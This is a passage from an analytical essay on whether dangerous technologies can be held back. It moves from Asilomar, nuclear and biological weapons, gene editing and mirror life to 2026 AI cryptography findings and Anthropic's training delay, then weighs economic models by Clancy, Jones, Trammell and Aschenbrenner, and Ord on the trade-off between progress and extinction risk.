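| Biological weapons | The United States from 1969 and most other states, but not the Soviet Union | The Soviet breach lasted about 20 years | Small for states with nuclear weapons |
| Heritable gene editing | Nearly all scientists, and at least 75 countries by law or policy | Since 2015, with one known breach, in 2018 | Lost options for a small number of families |
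| Mirror life | Scientists who might have built it | Since December 2024 | Possible cheaper production of some drugs |

The 11 scientists feared that bacteria carrying foreign genes might spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar in California replaced their pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. In 1978 the rules forced a Harvard team to take its work on the human insulin gene to a British military laboratory, because it could not find a secure enough one in the United States. Even so, human insulin made by bacteria reached patients in 1982. The dangers the scientists had feared did not appear, so the pause may have protected nobody, but it also did very little harm.

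Asilomar was an easy case, however, because few laboratories could do the experiments, the people asking for the pause led the field, and nobody expected to lose a war by waiting a few months.

Nuclear weapons are a much harder test, and von Neumann's argument holds only partly for them. He was right that the useful and harmful techniques are close to each other. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The knowledge spread too. Nielsen mentions at least two people who worked out plausible designs for home-made bombs in the 1970s.

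In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but more than half a century later only nine do. Governments kept the weapons rare without a world government to enforce limits, even long after they had lost control of the knowledge needed to build them. Many countries relied on American protection instead of building their own bombs, and inspectors could watch the scarce materials that every bomb needs.

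By contrast, the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons provided for no inspections, and the same laboratory can make a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its secret programme. Western governments learned how large it was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Von Neumann predicted this outcome, and it supports Deutsch's worry that bad actors would ignore a moratorium on gain-of-function research. But the Americans, who had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, lost little by complying with the treaty.

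Gene editing shows that people can sometimes restrict one use of a technology while allowing another, even when both depend on the same knowledge. In 2015 the organizers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until the method was safe and society broadly agreed. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Other scientists used the same tool, CRISPR, to treat sickle cell disease in patients, and regulators approved the treatment in 2023. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can avoid it by testing embryos, so the restriction does little harm. The restraint may not last, since several American start-ups began pursuing embryo editing in 2025.

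The effort to prevent mirror life is the most ambitious attempt to hold back a technology, because nobody has built any. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium would be made of molecules with the opposite handedness. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium and few predators could eat it, so it might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. They estimated that building one would take at least a decade, and asked researchers not to try. One of the 38, Kate Adamala, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

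This is an unusually good response to the Collingridge dilemma, since the scientists identified a danger before any company or army depended on the technology. Their restraint also keeps most of the benefits available. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and chemists can make many of them without a living organism. It is hard to decide where to stop, because a mirror ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins) would make such drugs easier to produce but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. The restraint has lasted only two years and has not yet stopped anyone from making money, so it is too early to say whether it will hold.

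The cases suggest that von Neumann was right about knowledge but too pessimistic about controlling what people do with it. Restraint has lasted where outsiders could see a breach, or where the forbidden step was distinct and few people wanted to take it. It failed where a government could hide the work and expected to gain from it.

### Cryptography in December 2026

AI has now created a case in which knowledge itself is dangerous. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that during 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

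In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency also wanted the companies to confine any later work to a small team coordinating with it. VandeHei reports that the Trump administration asked for a pause, that it is unclear whether every company complied, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the results. The NSA has since disputed the reports (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

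Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI replied in a joint statement on 5 December but did not announce a pause. They confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said that these posed no immediate threat. They have restricted access to the findings, are not publishing their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. The weaknesses do not affect newer "post-quantum" encryption, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their own systems to it by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned.

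Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on cryptography, had argued the day before that officials should not slow the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Her reasons are that people trust codes that have survived attacks, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. She accepts that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries, particularly when defenders need time to prepare. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that.

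Research that finds weaknesses in encryption can make secrets safer if it leads to a public warning. Suppose hostile researchers will find the same weaknesses in two years. Without a warning, moving to safer encryption takes six years, so secrets are exposed for four. With a warning, the move takes three years, so secrets are exposed for one. Even if a spy steals the findings on the first day, secrets are exposed for three years, which is still better than four.

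The example also shows why the NSA might reasonably want a pause *after* the first discovery. Once everyone has the warning, turning a weakness into a working attack may not speed up the move much, but it creates something worth stealing. Goldwasser's argument that rivals will get there anyway is weaker here, because defenders need a delay of a year or two. Secrecy could be useful even if it lasts no longer than von Neumann's half a decade.

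All parties agree that the details should stay secret for now. Knodel (2026) similarly argues in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. But the public has to take a good deal on trust. VandeHei reports that the government has already had several unreleased models rejected or pulled back, and compares its hidden role to a secret regulatory regime. Outsiders cannot check whether such a regime blocks the right things.

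### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic has also tried slowing its own progress. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making models behave as intended). The company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on making later models more capable.

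Anthropic's training delay will probably slow AI very little, because its rivals can keep working. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) calls the announcement a step in the right direction but not a big enough one. Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks countries would probably have to coordinate.

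Waiting periods may do more, because they apply to every new model. Gould and Bostock calculated in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026) that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei wants the law to require, by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two.

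Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and the 14-day wait to slowing down to 85. But a delay can help even if it doesn't slow the whole field. If Anthropic spends the six weeks making its next model harder to steal or misuse, the public gains some safety even if a rival releases a similar model on schedule. Restraint on this scale also doesn't seem to frighten investors. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news.

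A longer delay would require rivals to slow down together. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, warns that no company or country wants to slow down alone and that the tools for controlling everyone's pace do not yet exist. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China insisted on racing, he would want research to resume, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because it would deny people the benefits of AI and might let authoritarian states build it first.

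A panel of forecasters at the Swift Centre estimated a 19 per cent chance that deliberate pacing will cause a delay of a year or more in the arrival of AI able to outperform top experts (Oscar, in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*).

### Making society harder to harm

If holding technology back is so difficult, governments could do more to help society withstand it. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued for this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think that people and organizations will adapt slowly, and that the pace of adaptation will determine how soon AI has most of its effects. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that confining powerful AI to a few companies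 would make society more fragile, because so much would depend on those companies never failing.

Resilience adopts the part of differential technological development that builds protections, but does not try to slow harmful technologies. It therefore avoids von Neumann's problem almost entirely, because nobody has to decide in advance which inventions are harmful. A hospital that keeps backups of its records can recover from an attack whether a criminal, a foreign army or a faulty model caused it. Clean indoor air protects people from natural germs as well as engineered ones, so the money spent on it is not wasted if no engineered germ is ever released.

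If organizations adopt new technology slowly, many of its harms will arrive slowly too, which gives defenders time. The main weakness of this argument is that a small criminal group can adopt technology faster than a hospital, which has to retrain thousands of staff and wait for next year's budget. Nielsen makes the same point about fire, which is much easier to start than to defend against.

Resilience also works only when a defence is possible. Better backups and cleaner air would not protect forests and crops from a mirror bacterium, and nobody has a plausible way to do so. Persuading a few dozen laboratories not to build the organism is cheaper and more likely to work than preparing to survive it.

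## Whether faster progress is worth its risks

Governments can't always choose technologies one at a time. When they give universities more money or reform a grant agency, they may speed up the development of both vaccines and engineered viruses. Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate whether faster progress in general is worth the danger.

Clancy made one of the most detailed attempts to weigh the benefits of faster progress against its risks in 2024, while working for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He compared the past benefits of science with forecasts of one danger, that small groups will engineer viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He calls the period when they could do this the "time of perils" and assumes that faster science would bring it on sooner.

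### What a year of science is worth

Clancy introduces the calculation by imagining a parent who knows the time of perils will begin on the day a child is born. The parent can delay it a year, but only by stopping all science for that year.

Suppose the time of perils adds *d* to everyone's chance of dying each year. A year of science then exposes the child to one more dangerous year. If the child dies, the grandchild will never be born, so the expected cost is 2*d* lifetimes. Only the grandchild benefits, because discoveries take decades to reach most people. The benefit has two parts:

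- **Income.** Clancy estimates that a year of science raises incomes by 0.25 per cent in every later year. On his scale, welfare rises with the logarithm of income and a healthy year at today's income is worth 2, so each year of life becomes about 0.125 per cent better.
- **Health.** World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about a third of a year annually. Clancy credits science with 56 per cent of that rise, so a year of science lengthens a life by about 0.26 per cent.

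Together these make the grandchild's life about 0.39 per cent better. Science is worth continuing if 2*d* is less than that, that is, if *d* is below about 0.2 per cent.

The full model covers everyone in the world and all later generations. Clancy assumes that the time of perils starts in about 15 years, but the benefits of today's science take 74 years to arrive. A discovery takes about 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person, whereas a new virus could spread across the world in weeks. He also assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, for instance through advanced AI, that past trends are no longer a guide.

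He expresses the result as a multiple of the good done by giving the same money to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

| Assumption about engineered pandemics | Added risk of death per year | Return on science, as a multiple of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| No time of perils | 0 | 69 |
| Superforecasters' estimate | 0.0021% | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts' estimate | 0.0385% | 48 |
| Break-even point | 0.13% | 0 |

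These figures come from the version Clancy prefers, in which medical progress gradually slows. In a simpler version, medical progress keeps lowering death rates indefinitely, and the return without a time of perils is 331 times the benchmark. The break-even point hardly changes, at about 0.15 per cent. Engineered pandemics would have to kill one and a half times as many people every year as COVID-19 did in 2021 to reach that point.

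### The tournament forecasts

Clancy took his estimates of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. About 170 people, including 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts, made forecasts, debated them online and then revised them.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an engineered germ kills over 1% of humanity by 2100 | 4% | 10% | About 3 |
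| Added risk of death per year in the time of perils | 0.0021% | 0.0385% | About 20 |
| Added risk of extinction per year in the time of perils | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 | About 140 |

The forecasters gave the figures in the first row directly, while Clancy inferred those in the other two rows from their answers to several questions. The two groups disagree much more about the worst disasters than about smaller ones.

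If we leave out disasters that end civilization, faster science is worthwhile whichever group is right, because even the experts' estimate of added deaths is less than a third of the break-even point.

Extinction changes this, because it also eliminates everything that would have come afterwards. Clancy measures the value of the future in years of present welfare, each equal to the welfare of everyone now alive for one year. With the experts' forecasts, he would prefer to pause science if the future is worth more than about 95 of these years, or about 470 in the simpler version. With the superforecasters' forecasts, the threshold is about 19,000 years, or 91,000 in the simpler version.

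### An illustrative break-even rule

A simplified rule, which is an illustration and not Clancy's own formula, shows how these numbers fit together. Let *B* be the benefit of speeding up science by a year and *V* the value of the future, both in years of present welfare. Let *r* be the added risk of extinction. Speeding up is worthwhile if

*B* > *r* × *V*.

Clancy's preferred version implies that *B* is about 0.02 or 0.03. At 0.02, a year of science is worth about as much as an extra week of life for everyone now alive, and the highest acceptable risk is 0.02 divided by *V*.

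| Value of the future (*V*) | Highest acceptable *r* | Worthwhile on the experts' forecast? | Worthwhile on the superforecasters' forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 5,000 | No, narrowly | Yes |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 50,000 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 500,000 | No | Yes, narrowly |
| 100,000 years | 1 in 5 million | No | No |

People can reasonably choose very different values for *V*. Clancy mentions the economist Tyler Cowen, who expects about 10 billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If they were ten times as rich as we are, each of their years would be worth about 2.2 of ours, so 10,000 such years would be worth 22,000 of ours. That would make the risks of faster science outweigh its benefits, even on the superforecasters' forecast.

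Giving less weight to later years makes *V* smaller. If incomes grow by 1 per cent a year and the population is stable, the future is worth about 95 years at an annual discount rate of 1.4 per cent, and about 19,000 years at 0.05 per cent. In 2023 the US government recommended a rate of 1.1 per cent for the very long run. At that rate, the experts' forecast would still count against faster science in Clancy's preferred version.

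A high risk of extinction also reduces *V*, as the philosopher David Thorstad has argued. If humanity faced a 1 per cent risk every year for ever, it could expect to last only about another 100 years, and there would be little future to protect. People who believe that the danger is great and that the future is enormously valuable must therefore believe that the danger will pass.

At the other extreme, someone who thinks humanity might settle the galaxy could set *V* at a billion years or more. The highest acceptable risk would then be 1 in 50 billion. Nobody can estimate the effect of a research budget that precisely, so the rule is no practical help at such values.

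### Jones on growth and AI

Clancy left out the risks of AI, mainly because companies drive its progress and he was studying science done mostly in universities. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should keep using an AI that makes it much richer but might destroy it.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction each year people use it. If they stop, they keep their gains but grow no richer. Another year of AI is worth having as long as the 10 per cent gain is greater than 1 per cent of the value of staying alive. People should therefore stop when they value a year of life at ten times a year's consumption. Jones assumes that this ratio starts at six and rises as people get richer.

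The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

- If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times as rich, with a one in three chance of extinction along the way.
- If every doubling adds half as much as the one before, they should stop after about four and a half years. They would be 57 per cent richer and would have taken a risk of about 4 per cent.

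The results surprised Jones, according to SIEPR, the Stanford policy institute where he is a senior fellow. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which the risk of extinction grows with consumption. When extra consumption loses its value quickly, a planner should accept very little risk, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

This argument for caution is weaker if AI also cures diseases. Jones finds that a planner who expects AI to reduce ordinary deaths should accept a much larger risk of extinction, because extra years of life keep their value. As in Bostrom's calculation about superintelligence, the choice then depends partly on weighing the lives AI could save against the lives it could end.

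Jones treats the risk as fixed, but people can also keep using AI and pay to reduce the risk. In a 2025 follow-up, he calculated that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing AI's existential risk would probably be justified, even for people who care nothing about future generations.

### Getting through the danger faster

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, argue that faster progress may make extinction less likely. They assume that each level of technology carries its own yearly risk of catastrophe. If that risk never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast progress is. If it does fall towards zero, faster progress means fewer years at the dangerous levels.

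For example, suppose a society must pass through a stage of technology with a 0.2 per cent risk of extinction a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5 per cent. If the society moves twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 4.9 per cent. Stopping halfway would be the worst choice, because it would leave the society in danger permanently.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also argue that the risk should fall as people get richer and buy more safety. The yearly risk first rises with technology and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve" after a similar one that economists have proposed for pollution. In their main model, humanity can survive in the long run only if extra consumption loses its value faster than in Jones's 40-year case, because otherwise people keep taking too many risks.

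In their numerical example, the present risk is 0.1 per cent a year and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of long-run survival. Jumping ten years ahead would skip about 1.1 percentage points of risk and raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 points. The improvement is modest, but advocates of slowing down expect faster progress to reduce the chance of survival.

Clancy offers some evidence that science responds to danger in this way. American funding for infectious disease research rose sharply after AIDS appeared, and again when officials feared bioterrorism in the 2000s. After May 2020, about 5 per cent of new scientific papers were about COVID-19. The tournament's biosecurity experts also expected the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic to fall from about 0.4 per cent in 2030–2050 to about 0.1 per cent later in the century.

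The argument fails if the danger comes from developing technologies rather than from living with them. Suppose the society must make 50 inventions, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying it. The total risk is again about 9.5 per cent, but now it is the same whether the inventions take 50 years or 25, and stopping early does reduce it. In Bostrom's urn and Jones's model, the danger also comes from development. The danger from nuclear weapons comes more from living with them, because a war could start in any year that they exist. The first superintelligent AI would be a development risk if the main danger came from switching it on.

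Trammell and Aschenbrenner also assume that everything speeds up together. They show that acceleration can make survival impossible if safety depends on something that takes a fixed time, such as rival states learning to trust inspections. Their Kuznets curve requires governments to make roughly the right choices. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, objected that countries, however rich they become, may keep spending on dangerous technology because they fear their rivals. The nuclear arms race supports this objection, since the richest countries built most of the weapons.

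Although the paper favours growth, it does not support Andreessen's hostility to regulation either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that faster growth helps largely because it brings strict regulation sooner. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that some positive rate of growth, possibly a high one, usually minimizes the total risk. Growth above that rate increases the risk.

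### When a year's progress adds nothing

In *On the value of advancing progress*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2024) asks what people would gain if all kinds of progress suddenly moved a year ahead. He shows that the answer depends on whether the end of humanity would also come a year sooner.

Suppose that welfare is 100 this year and rises by 1 each year, and that humanity has 100 years left. The yearly values run from 100 to 199 and add up to 14,950. If everything moves a year ahead, the values start at 101. There are two possibilities:

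- If something unrelated to progress, such as an asteroid, ends the story on a fixed date, humanity gains a final year worth 200 in place of the first one worth 100. The total rises to 15,050.
- If humanity ends when it reaches a certain level of technology, the end comes a year sooner. People live through the same history with the first year missing, and the total falls to 14,850.

In the second case, each generation may still be better off than the previous one, and progress may feel just as beneficial. But speeding it up adds nothing and takes away a year. With these numbers, faster progress would be worthwhile only if the first case were more likely than the second.

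Ord concludes that we know too little about how humanity might end for the usual argument for advancing progress to succeed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer one answer by describing a third case, in which faster progress makes humanity less likely to end at all. Ord suggests either studying further how progress and humanity's end are connected or advancing some kinds of progress relative to others, as supporters of differential technological development propose.

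Advocates of progress could reply that we should discount the distant future, so a year lost at the end hardly matters. Ord answers, in a passage quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord’s ‘critique’ of progress studies?*, that this would be "robbing tomorrow to pay for today". That seems right as a criticism of pure impatience, but it has less force against people who, like Clancy, discount the future because they doubt they can predict how their actions will affect it.

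### Whose forecasts to trust

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. He gives three main reasons.

The tournament asked people to predict one another's forecasts, and those who did this best expected less danger. Among the superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the risk of human extinction from all causes by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and the worst fifth put it at 7 per cent. The less worried people may have understood the arguments better. But people often assume that others think as they do, which gives anyone with a typical opinion an advantage at this task.

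People who worried about one danger also tended to worry about unrelated ones. The third of participants most concerned about AI gave a probability of natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, that was 14 times as high as the least concerned third gave. Clancy suspects that pessimists are drawn to studying catastrophes. This is plausible, but we can't tell from it how much to correct their forecasts.

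Experts have also predicted too many biological attacks before. In a 2014 study, specialists estimated the chance that various groups would use biological weapons between 2013 and 2022. Their middle estimates added up to 2.75 attacks, but apparently only one occurred. Clancy acknowledges that this is very little evidence about extinction.

Later checks of the tournament give the superforecasters less support. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the questions whose answers were known and found no clear difference in overall accuracy between superforecasters and experts. It also found no clear link between forecasters' accuracy and how much long-term danger they expected. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. They gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the experts' 8.6 per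 cent. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. AI researchers did better but also underestimated it. In a December 2024 survey, their median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054, but it appears to have done so in September 2026.

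These mistakes undermine the idea that forecasters with a good record on ordinary questions will be as reliable about fast-moving technology, but they don't show that superforecasters have underestimated the risk of extinction. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or national income by now, so someone can misjudge what a technology can do and still be right about its consequences.

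They also matter for Clancy's calculation in another way. He assumes a 2 per cent chance each year of a radical change. That gives a 74 per cent chance that past trends will still hold in 15 years, when the danger begins, and a 22 per cent chance that they will still hold in 74 years, when the benefits of today's science arrive. If rapid progress in AI raised the yearly chance to 5 per cent, the first figure would fall to 46 per cent and the second to about 2 per cent. Faster AI would therefore remove a far larger share of the benefits he counts than of the dangers.

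Even Clancy's own probabilities don't show that faster science is worth the risk. If the experts are right, he thinks there is an even chance that the dangerous discoveries have already been made, and the same chance that faster science would help people escape the danger. That leaves about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction. But 6 per cent of the experts' estimate is about 1 in 70,000, which is too high under the simplified rule if the future is worth more than 1,400 years. The cases where faster science makes people safer could offset this risk, but nobody knows by how much.

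Clancy declines to calculate an overall answer, because he distrusts models that go so far beyond experience. He recommends pursuing faster science and lower risk as separate goals, with more weight on the first. This approach is sensible for most research, since a government can fund both cancer trials and pandemic defences. Clancy accepts that it doesn't work where the two goals conflict directly, which they may do in gain-of-function research.

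AI may eventually produce better forecasts. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, but that researchers don't yet know how far this success extends to other kinds. Forecasts about extinction are particularly hard to test, because nobody would be alive to score one that turned out to be too low.

### Deutsch against probabilities of doom

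Deutsch thinks all such numbers are meaningless. In the dialogue Walker hosted in 2023, he argued that probability applies to random physical processes, such as which patient walks into which doctor's surgery, whereas the future of civilization depends on vast numbers of unknown forces, so its real probability is unknowable. He thinks someone who puts the risk of doom from AI at 10 per cent is describing the contents of their own mind.

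Deutsch also thinks the question is a trap. Answering zero means claiming that no evidence could ever change your mind. But anyone who answers even one in a million has already lost the argument, because the other side will say that the end of civilization is infinitely bad and that we must prevent it no matter what we give up. He would rather discuss what would happen if somebody built a particular machine.

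Pinker saw more value in assigning probabilities to single events. He replied that people can bet on such events, including an election or a resignation, and that over many bets they will make money only if their degrees of confidence match the world. He cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research shows that people who carefully assign and update probabilities regularly outperform pundits with big ideas. Stating a number also helps people avoid errors, such as thinking an event is more likely within one year than within ten. Deutsch answered that successful bettors profit from knowledge, and that their feelings of confidence are irrelevant.

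Pinker's reply is convincing for events that resemble earlier ones but much weaker for extinction, because nobody can bet on it repeatedly or collect winnings afterwards. He accepted this limit, saying that where our ignorance is "spectacular" we may in effect be picking numbers at random. The 140-fold gap between the two groups in the tournament suggests that estimates for engineered pandemics are close to random.

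But Deutsch's trap works only if the loss is infinite. In the simplified rule, a risk of one in a million is acceptable as long as the future is worth less than 20,000 years of present welfare. A small risk therefore doesn't automatically outweigh the benefits of faster progress, though people can dispute how much the future is worth.

Governments that refuse to estimate the added risk of extinction still have to decide how much research to fund and how carefully to control it, and those decisions imply a view of how large the risk is. Suppose a government thinks that the future is worth 10,000 years and speeds up science by a year for the benefits Clancy describes. If it is acting consistently, it must believe that the added risk is below 1 in 500,000.
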